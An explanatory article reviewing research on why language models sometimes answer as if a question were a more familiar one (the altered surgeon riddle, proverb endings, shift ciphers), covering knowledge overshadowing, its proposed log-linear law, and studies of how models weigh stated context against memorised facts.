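# When familiar story patterns override stated facts in language models

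## What it means for a familiar story pattern to override a stated fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a question as though it were a better-known question that it resembles. The usual illustration is a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but many people miss this because they picture a man.

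Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to state explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father. They gave this version to several commercial models and reported in July 2025 that some still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The researchers also changed a standard medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In their version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents as if they had refused.

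The evidence on how models newer than mid-2025 handle the surgeon riddle is anecdotal. In at least one exchange posted online in 2026, a chatbot gave the father as the answer to a close variant and pointed out the change from the famous version, but single exchanges cannot establish an error rate. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of error on thirty other riddles, each paired with an altered version that removed the trick. It tested nine models with reasoning mode off, so they did not write out intermediate steps before answering. Estimated accuracy on the altered riddles ranged from 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas people found the altered versions easier than the originals. So even if the newest models now answer variants of the surgeon riddle correctly, this kind of error was still common in strong models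 of early 2026, at least when they answered straight away.

### Next-word prediction, context and memory

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Later training turns the model into a helpful assistant, but it still writes its answers one token at a time.

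Each prediction draws on both the context and the model's parametric knowledge. The context is all the text the model is given before it answers, including the question and any documents or instructions. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what the model retains in its weights from training. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model predicts "Paris" from memory. But if the context contains a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, the correct answer to a question about the capital in that story is "Lyon". Researchers call this disagreement between memory and context a knowledge conflict.

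Language models also memorize longer patterns. A template here is a sequence of events, roles or question and answer that recurs often in training data. One example is the surgeon riddle and its solution. Another is the ethics case that begins with parents refusing treatment and ends with a discussion of whether the doctors may go ahead. A model trained on enough copies of either is likely to follow the opening with the ending.

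Psychologists described something similar in people long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett reported that English readers retelling a Native American story dropped or changed what was strange to them, turning canoes into boats, for example. He attributed this to schemas, organised bodies of past experience that shape what a person takes in and recalls. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described the script, a stock sequence of events for a familiar situation. A reader who learns that a man ordered lobster in a restaurant, paid and left will assume that he ate it. The script is useful there because it fills a gap in the text, whereas the altered surgeon riddle has no gap to fill.

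Medical researchers have borrowed another term from psychology, the Einstellung effect, for the habit of applying a practised method where it no longer fits. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes this effect in models answering medical questions that depart from textbook cases. The explanation it favours comes from Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who hypothesised that training on next-word prediction rewards probabilistic strategies more than it builds robust deduction. The analogy with human habits covers only behaviour, which could have quite different internal causes in a model.

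### Three tests for an override

A stated fact is one that appears in the context and settles the answer. An override is an error in which the model gives the answer that fits the familiar story pattern even though a stated fact rules it out. Many other wrong answers look like overrides, so the definition needs tests that researchers can apply to tell them apart.

First, the text must state the deciding fact. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure poet, when nothing in the context mentions it, has not overridden a stated fact. The same is true of a model that misses a condition the reader has to supply. *BrainBench*, a collection of brainteasers, includes questions in which someone must choose between walking and driving to a nearby car wash or repair shop. Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, but here the car has to come too. Models averaged 40% on this category,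 and *BrainBench* (2026) attributes the errors to a failure to apply knowledge, since the models have the information that a car wash requires a car. The cause may well be the same as in an override, but the questions never state the requirement, so the result cannot show how models treat a stated fact.

The stated fact must also rule out the template's answer, which is easy to get wrong when altering a riddle. In one riddle that Fascendini and colleagues used, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The horse no longer has to be called Sunday, but it still could be, and the researchers accepted that answer under their more lenient scoring. In another of their riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, because they are a grandfather, a father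 and a son. If the catch is changed to four fish, three people taking one each would leave a fish over, so giving the three-person answer would be an override. But if someone shortens the surgeon riddle by leaving out the father and never gives the surgeon's sex, "his mother" is still a good answer and not an override.

The model must also answer correctly when the same problem comes in unfamiliar wording. Otherwise, its error may come from difficulty with the reasoning itself. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One well-known puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, and the proof takes some work. The researchers changed 13 to 15, which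 makes the answer an easy yes, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. They then moved the easy problem to a new setting, with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

On 64 such problems, all nine models did better in the new setting than in the wording that resembled the famous puzzle. The gain was smallest for OpenAI's o3, from 75% to 80%, and largest for GPT-4o, from 33% to 52%. This is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors, but it may not have caused all of them. GPT-4o failed 67% of the problems in the familiar wording and still failed 48% in the new setting, so the wording accounts for at least 19 percentage points of its failures. The true figure could be higher, because the overall percentages don't show which individual problems changed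 from wrong to right.

Other tasks from Malek and colleagues show ordinary reasoning errors. They asked models which of four assignments of true and false made a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98% of the time when the formulas were up to four levels deep, but only 35% to 43% of the time when they were up to twelve levels deep, where guessing would score 25%. These tasks had no famous story for the model to repeat, and errors accumulated as the work got longer.

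Finally, the wrong answer has to be the template's answer. In May 2025 a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, simonw (2025), gave Claude Sonnet 4 a version of the riddle with an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". Claude's preferred explanation was that the boy had two fathers. The riddle clearly influenced this wrong answer, because Claude assumed there was something to explain when the obvious reading needs no second father. But the answer is not an override, because it accepts the stated fact that the surgeon is the boy's father and drops the template's solution. simonw (2025) then added an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it. Claude quoted the words about the boy's father and noted that they changed the riddle, but still proposed two fathers.

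How many errors meet this last requirement depends on how strictly one reads it. Malek and colleagues had people compare solutions to all 97 of their simplified puzzles with the solutions to the originals. Of the 97, o1 got 39 wrong. In 22 of these, its solution almost exactly matched the original puzzle's, and in another 10 it carried over some other inappropriate material. Fascendini and colleagues used a broader category and found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved an inventive reading where a literal one would have done. This includes newly invented tricks as well as the memorised one, so the figure is an upper limit on overrides in their data rather than a count.

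The surgeon example appears to meet two of these requirements. The rewording requirement is only presumed to be met, because Mount Sinai describes no control in which the same family relation appears in an unfamiliar story. It would be surprising if a commercial model from 2025 could not repeat a relationship that a sentence had just stated, but the control would still be needed to confirm that it can.

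### The balance in odds

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a model has only two candidate answers to the altered riddle, "his mother" and "his father", and that the familiar wording alone favours "his mother" by 50 to 1. The stated fact multiplies the odds of "his father" by a factor that depends on how much weight the model gives it. With the same template, the model therefore favours "his mother" if that factor is below 50 and "his father" if it is above 50.

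| Weight of the stated fact | Odds of "his mother" against "his father" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 1/20 | "his father" leads 20 to 1, a probability of about 95% |
| 10 to 1 | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 | "his mother" leads 5 to 1, a probability of about 83% |

Researchers often use the logarithm of such a ratio, the log-odds, because it turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, the familiar wording contributes +1.7. The heavily weighted fact contributes −3, for a total of −1.3, and the lightly weighted one contributes −1, for a total of +0.7. The two answers are equally likely when the total is zero, which here would take a fact weighted 50 to 1.

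In the losing case, the fact still reduced the template's lead from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1. An override can therefore happen even when the model uses the sentence, if it uses it too little.

The calculation also helps with an objection that Fascendini and colleagues discuss. If nearly every riddle-shaped question in the training data needs an inventive answer, then perhaps giving one is rational statistical inference. They reply that, under either description, the models are not evaluating whether the content calls for such an answer. In the calculation, starting at 50 to 1 may be quite sensible, because most people who type out the riddle want the usual solution. But a weight of only 10 to 1 is hard to defend for a sentence that makes that solution impossible. It would make sense if the person asking had probably misremembered the riddle, as people sometimes do, but the words "emphatically male"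 are too deliberate to be a slip.

Some evidence suggests that stronger templates do more harm. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, taking a close match as a sign of memorisation. Each standard deviation of improvement in the match was associated with 1.43 times the odds of a correct answer on the original riddle and 0.76 times the odds on the altered one. These are modest correlations, and memorisation does not fully explain accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, yet they were at opposite ends of the accuracy range on the altered versions. In the terms of the calculation, the two models seem to have had templates of similar strength but to have given the stated facts very different weights, though the experiment did not measure those weights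 directly.

### What "rare" refers to

Accounts of these errors usually contrast a frequent pattern with a rare fact, but "rare" can mean several things. One is that a word is rare, as when Malek and colleagues replaced single-letter names in some of their logic problems with strings of twenty random characters. On the deepest formulas, o1's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at 82%.

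A combination can be rare even when each of its parts is common. "Surgeon", "father" and "son" are everyday words, and many surgeons are fathers. But training data seldom contains a version of this riddle that states this relationship and then asks how it is possible. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a more frequent pattern suppresses a condition that is rare in this sense and shares most of the pattern's words.

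The outcome may instead be rare, as when driving is the sensible way to make a very short trip. The question's words and their arrangement can be ordinary even though its correct answer is seldom right for questions that sound like it.

A fact can be rare in one sense but not in another, and studies measure different kinds of rarity. McCoy and colleagues, as Malek and colleagues summarise them, found that accuracy depends on how likely the formulation of the task, the input or the output is to appear in training data. The memorisation test in *The Riddle Riddle* measures how well a model reproduces the original riddle, not how often anything like the altered version occurs. Outside researchers cannot count occurrences in the training data of most commercial models, because the developers do not release it, so they rely on stand-ins such as a puzzle's popularity on the web. A finding that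 templates override "rare" facts may therefore rest on a count of words or combinations, or on a judgement about what usually happens, and a result for one kind of rarity may not apply to another.

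## How frequency in the training data weakens a rare condition

A language model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this error to illustrate knowledge overshadowing. The answer fits every word of the prompt except "singer", and it is presumably the name that most often follows the other words in training data.

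Unlike the altered surgeon riddle, this prompt does not contain the answer. The word "singer" rules out Kim, but the model still has to recall a singer from memory. Most experiments on overshadowing also use prompts that leave out the answer, so they show how frequency weakens a condition but don't always show a model contradicting its context.

### How the shared words take over

Zhang and colleagues define overshadowing with two sets of training statements that share most of their words but differ in one condition and in their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contains 50 statements that a famous politician in North Korea is Kim Jong Un, and 5 that a famous singer in North Korea is a particular singer. The shared words are "A famous … in North Korea is", and the conditions are "politician" and "singer".

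Of the 55 statements, 50 end in "Kim Jong Un", so the model learns a strong link from the shared words to that name. That link is enough to get the politician statements right, so the model can do well on most of its training text without making much use of the condition. When the prompt then contains "singer", the probability of "Kim Jong Un" given the whole prompt moves towards its probability given the shared words alone. Zhang and colleagues call this degradation. It affects the common condition too, but does no harm there because the shared words already make the right answer likely. A model that did not use the condition at all would give "Kim Jong Un" a probability of 50/55, or 91%, whichever word the prompt contained.

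To measure the effect, the researchers use a relative hallucination rate, R, where "hallucination" is the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact:

R = HR / RR

The recall rate (RR) is how often the model correctly gives the common answer when the prompt contains the common condition. The hallucination rate (HR) is how often it gives that same answer when the prompt contains the rare condition. If a model names Kim for 90% of the politician prompts and 45% of the singer prompts, R is HR/RR = 0.45/0.90, or 50%. Dividing by RR matters because a model that has barely learned the common answer will seldom give it for any prompt, so a low HR alone would be little evidence of how well it handles the rare condition.

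Two further quantities describe the imbalance. Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, here 50/5 = 10. Relative length, L, is the combined length of the shared words and the rare condition, divided by the length of the rare condition. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one word for the condition, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Since P is a ratio, a condition that appears thousands of times in training data can still be overridden by one that appears far more often.

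### The log-linear law

Nobody can count every way of expressing a fact in ordinary text, so Zhang and colleagues built statements out of random tokens. They report training models from scratch on these statements with P set to 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. In other runs they varied L from 1 to 100 and model size, S, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper gives the amount of training text as both 1.96 million and 19.6 million tokens, either of which is far less than the trillions used for a model like Llama 2. Its appendix also mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data, so it is unclear whether every model was trained from scratch.

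In these experiments, R rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

R(L) = β log(L/Lc)

R(S) = γ log(S/Sc)

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Raising P tenfold changes the rate by α log(10P/Pc) − α log(P/Pc) = α log 10, whatever P was to begin with. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 should therefore add as many percentage points as going from 10:1 to 100:1.

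*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports rates that can be used to check a log-linear law. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned models on the locations of invented events. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 51.2% at 10:1 to 74.4% at 100:1, or 23.2 points for a tenfold increase. A log-linear law drawn through those two results comes within about a point of the two results in between. But a rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. The last column below shows an alternative in which each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the common answer, so the rate levels off.

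| Ratio | Measured rate | Log-linear law | Fixed step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 25:1 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| 50:1 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 1,000:1 | | 97.6% | 89.0% |
| 10,000:1 | | 120.8% | 95.7% |

Both versions fit the measured range well, but only the log-linear one predicts an impossible rate beyond it. In the random-token data, the rate levels off as the ratio rises. Pythia-1B, a small research model, went from 38.9% at 10:1 to 80.3% at 25:1, then to 94.7% and 99.5%. In other results, the increases get larger at higher ratios. When Llama-2-7B had to learn the dates of invented events, going from 10:1 to 25:1 added 4.7 points, while going from 50:1 to 100:1 added 11.7. The law is therefore best read as a rough summary for moderate ratios. The rate also depends on more than the ratio. At 10:1, Llama-2-7B's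 rate was 45.7% for dates and 72.7% for questions containing "not".

The 2025 paper's stronger claim is that a law fitted to random tokens predicts errors on sentences. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial facts about times, places and people, and on logic and arithmetic, and found an average relative prediction error of 8.0%. At a true error rate of 50%, that is a miss of 4 percentage points. This is impressive for a formula with so few parts, but the test was small, with only ten rare statements per task at each ratio. The facts were also arbitrary. In one location example, the training answer for a company's move from Paris to London was "Istanbul", while five other events all had the answer "Dubai". A model can only get "Istanbul" by memorising it, so an error here means that it failed to recall a rare association, not that it misread the sentence.

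The paper also gives a theoretical argument based on an upper bound on a model's expected error on new examples of the common statements. The bound falls as m or L grows, and the researchers infer that the model is generalising the common pattern too widely. This inference fits the experiments, but a bound on errors for common statements does not show how often the model will get rare ones wrong. One of the bound's terms shrinks with the square root of m, and nothing in it produces the logarithm in the law.

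### What happens with more training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on similar random-token data and measured R after each pass through the data. R often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to zero.

Their explanation is based on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At first, the common statements account for most of the loss because there are more of them, so the weights change mainly to fit those. Once the model predicts them well, the rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and further training begins to separate the two conditions. Larger models started making the error sooner but recovered faster. Higher ratios had the same effect, though in this design a higher ratio also meant fewer rare statements to learn. Larger datasets slowed recovery.

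A measured rate of overshadowing therefore depends on when training stops. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in commercial-scale models because their training text is so large and varied that the rare cases never get enough attention, but they did not test this at that scale. The recovery they saw came from memorising the particular rare statements in the data, since these were made of random tokens and had no pattern to generalise from. It does not show that a model would follow a rare condition it had not seen before.

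### Frequency in ordinary text

To look for the effect outside artificial data, Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo, an open model whose developers also published its training text, Dolma. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the male combination in Dolma and none of the female one. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein, but the counts for that prompt differed by only 1.6 to 1, so the error may be due more to trouble with the word "not" than to frequency. The probe used only five prompts and included no comparison at balanced frequencies, so it provides examples of overshadowing but is a weak test of it.

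In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models a much larger set of natural questions: who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it, as a stand-in for its frequency in training data. In roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the subject, the wrong answer was more popular than the true one. In 20% to 40% of its errors, the wrong answer appeared alongside the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the true answer did.

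Those percentages are less striking than they look, because a model that picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the true ones would choose something more popular than the truth about half the time. The birthplaces give the best evidence of a pull towards frequent answers. The median wrong city had pages in 186 language editions, against 75 for the median true one, and ChatGPT kept repeating a small set of cities. For songs the gap was small, with medians of 39 for the wrong answers and 31.5 for the true ones. For films the true directors were more popular, with a median of 21 against 5 for the wrong ones. So popular answers displace rarer ones mainly where the model has learned little, and popularity cannot explain all its mistakes. The prompts also contained no passage with the answer, so these are errors of memory rather than cases where the model overrode a stated fact.

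### The proverb task and the effect of size

A task called MemoTrap comes closer to an override, because the prompt states how the answer must end. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote ending in the word "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar ending is "fonder". The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the two words, so guessing would score 50%. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) collected MemoTrap through a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It has 936 examples, and people who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time. The test has a loophole, because "fonder" could begin a longer ending that finishes with "heavy".

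Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of prompt in their fine-tuning experiments, with many statements that gave a proverb its usual ending and a few that required a different one. They also tested chat models directly on MemoTrap by asking them to write the ending. Without CoDA, the researchers' decoding method for strengthening the neglected condition, Llama-2-7B produced the required word for 28.8% of the proverbs and Mistral-7B for 31.3%.

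Prompt length also seems to matter. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a random event determines whether a cat in a box survives. When a prompt said the cat was already dead when it was put in the box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. When a longer prompt described the box's contents in more detail, still including the dead cat, GPT-4o answered 50%. This is a clear override, but it is only one pair of prompts, and the longer one also resembles the famous experiment more closely.

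In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, most model families got worse at MemoTrap as they grew, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found a partial reversal in PaLM, a family of Google models. Accuracy fell from 54.6% at 1 billion parameters to 33.5% at 8 billion and 31.0% at 62 billion, then rose to 40.2% at 540 billion. The smallest model scored close to chance and probably beat the larger ones only because it had not learned the proverbs. Adding one worked example with step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy to 82.5%.

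The size part of the overshadowing law has weaker support than the popularity part. In the random-token results from Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters averaged 77.3% and the one with 2.8 billion averaged 82.1%, a rise of less than 5 points for a more than seventeenfold increase in size. At 100:1, the smallest Pythia model had a higher rate than the largest, at 95.8% against 92.7%. Models of 6 to 7 billion parameters averaged around 90%, but they came from other families. In the 2025 fine-tuning runs, the researchers also updated these larger models after every example and the smaller ones after every sixteen, so the larger models received many more updates over the same data.

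Differences in training settings can easily look like an effect of model size. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a larger Pythia model seemed to memorise less than a smaller one, but only because it had trained at a lower learning rate, so each update changed its weights less. With the same settings, size mostly affected how fast the models memorised. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that overshadowing both starts and ends sooner in larger models.

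Work on newer models has not settled whether larger models overshadow more, partly because it measures other things. Ni and colleagues found that moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family did not weaken the link between a model's confidence in a wrong answer and how often that answer appears alongside the subject of the question. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of at least 70 billion. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found a similar minority of cases among models that handle images as well as text. Step-by-step reasoning reversed the smaller model's advantage in 101 of 375 such cases, but the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96. Neither study set a frequent pattern against a rare condition. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large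 Language Models*, still says larger models sometimes do worse because they favor a more probable wrong answer, but it relies on results from 2023. The claim that larger models overshadow more has not held up as a general law, and none of these studies tested it on the leading models of 2026.

### Frequent tasks and probable answers

The idea that frequency shapes accuracy predates the law. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the fact that the models are trained to predict the next word, which is called autoregression. They predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in training data and on questions whose correct answer is probable text, even when the task is mechanical and probability has no bearing on the answer.

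A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though both are equally simple to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

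The pattern held across larger samples. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. In the same two conditions, it reversed 97% and 53% of word lists correctly. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare variant.

These effects are broader than overshadowing because the wrong answer need not come from the more common task. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the familiar Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, would give 622.4. The unusual numbers made the model less accurate, but it did not substitute the familiar result.

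The same researchers later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model handled rare versions of tasks far better than earlier models had, and did about equally well on the common and rare versions in the original tests. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words to be sorted began with the same letter, the model did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also still did better when the answer was more probable, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

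The rare version of a task could require more reasoning even when accuracy was almost the same. When forming acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but it wrote far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could influence how the model writes each step or how it chooses between lines of reasoning. They could not examine either possibility directly because OpenAI disclosed the length of the reasoning but not its content.

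## What decides whether a model follows the passage or its memory

Frequency in training data affects which answer a model favours before the prompt states anything to the contrary. To measure how much a stated fact changes the answer, researchers create knowledge conflicts, usually by putting a false statement in the prompt and asking about it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They counted a reply containing "London" as following the context and one containing "Warsaw" as following memory. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave them almost 63,000 prompts. Other researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two names, and count the model as following the context if "London" is more probable.

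Answering "Warsaw" is not clearly a mistake, because the prompt does not say whether to accept the false statement, and someone who types it may well want the true capital. The experiment therefore shows whether the model follows the prompt or its memory, but it measures overrides only if the instructions make clear that the answer should come from the passage.

### Why the early studies disagreed

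Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited the passages that came with real questions. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. After they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

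M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is how often the model gives the old answer after the edit, and p(substitute) is how often it gives the new one. If a model gives the old answer 20% of the time, the new one 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes answers that are neither old nor new, although they were common in these tests.

Their main model, a version of Google's T5, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions it had seen in fine-tuning, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and only 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. So most of the competing memory seems to have come from fine-tuning on this task. The models had also trained on passages found by a search system, which did not always contain the answer, so they could learn not to depend on the passage. A model trained on passages that always contained the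 answer relied on memory far less. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages at once and still found 2% to 15% memorised answers after altering all of them.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were part of the problem, because swapping one name leaves other clues in place. In one of their examples, the edited text described London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They tested eight models on edited passages and on new passages that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answer. The models often gave the remembered answer with the edited passages but mostly gave the false one with the new passages. When given two new passages that contradicted its memory and none that supported it, GPT-4 chose the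 remembered answer over the false one only 8.9% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 3.7% of the time.

The same models saw both kinds of passage, so the difference must come from the passages. Coherence may not be the only cause, because the new passages also tended to make the false claim more than once. One of them called Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited the government's website as proof and added that the royal palace was there. That is much more evidence than a single swapped name. The studies also used different kinds of model. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the answers, while Xie and colleagues used general-purpose models. Coherence therefore explains part of the disagreement, but nobody has measured how much.

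Models relied on memory more when Xie and colleagues gave them one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. GPT-4 chose the remembered answer about 65% of the time, and 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. When two passages contradicted its memory and only one supported it, it still chose the remembered answer half the time. The order of the passages mattered even more for Llama-2-7B, which chose the remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

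Tests that use artificial conflicts may also exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes a comparison with documents collected for checking real claims. Those documents rarely conflicted directly with the models' memory, and models rejected the context less often than in the artificial tests.

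### Model size in the 31-model replication

In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment in *Memory vs. Context?*, using 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They added five other kinds of fact from ParaConflict, a dataset introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). ParaConflict presents each false claim both as a single sentence and as a fluent passage based on a template GPT-4o wrote and researchers checked.

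With the single sentence, larger models tended to give more memorised answers. The correlation in the table compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by memorised answers, so +1 would mean that every larger model gave more of them than every smaller one.

| Fact | Average share of memorised answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 30% | +0.48 |
| Country's official language | 58% | +0.43 |
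| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 7% | +0.81 |
| All six | 24% | +0.53 |

One reason is that a model cannot answer from memory if it never learned the answer. Even without a conflict, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name 85% or more of the capitals and languages, the two kinds of fact with the weakest correlations. Much of the effect of size is therefore probably due to larger models having learned more facts, rather than being less likely to follow the context when they have learned the answer.

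The trend also has large exceptions. Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised capital for about 64% of prompts, but Pythia-6.9B did so for only about 34%. Among the Qwen3 models further trained as assistants, size had almost no correlation (+0.14) with how often they gave the memorised capital. This further training shifted some model families toward memory and others toward the passage.

### When frequency stops mattering

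Yu and colleagues could count how often names appear in Pythia's training text because that text is public. Pythia answered from memory more often when the country or the false capital was common in the text. For example, it was more likely to accept Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, as another country's capital than Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names. Their model was more likely to accept a popular substitute, at least on questions close to its fine-tuning data. The frequency of the remembered fact thus has a more consistent effect than the frequency of the name that replaces it.

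Fouilhé and colleagues could not count names in the training text of every model, so they estimated how common each country's name is from a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They considered the effect confirmed in a model if the correlation between a name's frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3 and the share of memorised answers was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of names than for the rarest tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions and another nine met one. In Pythia-12B, the share of memorised answers rose from 10.9% for the rarest names to 74.5% for the most common.

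The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models were trained on so much text, reportedly 36 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, that they learned even rarely mentioned capitals well. Frequency would then matter only for facts that a model has not fully learned. The second is that the researchers' estimate of frequency does not match Qwen3's training text.

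Their results count against the second explanation. The same estimate worked well for the smaller Qwen3 base models, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.72, and those models presumably saw similar text. The first explanation fits better if size also matters, because the smaller models reportedly trained on just as many tokens.

Qwen3-14B may also have shown no frequency effect simply because it rarely gave the memorised capital. It did so for at most 2.4% of prompts in any frequency group, which left almost no room for a difference between groups. But this cannot explain the result for the base version of the same model, which gave memorised answers to about 28% of prompts and also showed no frequency effect.

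Exact counts support the effect in small models. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The more often two entities appeared together in that text, the harder it was to change the model's answer about them with a statement in the prompt. The first explanation predicts a frequency effect in models this small and trained on so little text, so these results cannot show what happens in a large, heavily trained model.

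Frequency may also be a proxy for other properties of a fact. Augenstein reports that a fact's popularity predicted resistance to the context less well than how often the fact changes. Surprisingly, models resisted the context more on facts that change regularly than on facts that never do.

### The wording around the fact

Replacing the single false sentence with ParaConflict's fluent passage made all 31 models follow the context more often. The median gain was 19 percentage points. The smallest was 1 point, for two GPT-2 models, and the largest was 57, for Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39% to 97%. With the passage, 27 models followed the context at least 90% of the time. The exceptions were the smallest Pythia model and the three Ministral-3 Instruct models, which stayed between 71% and 76%.

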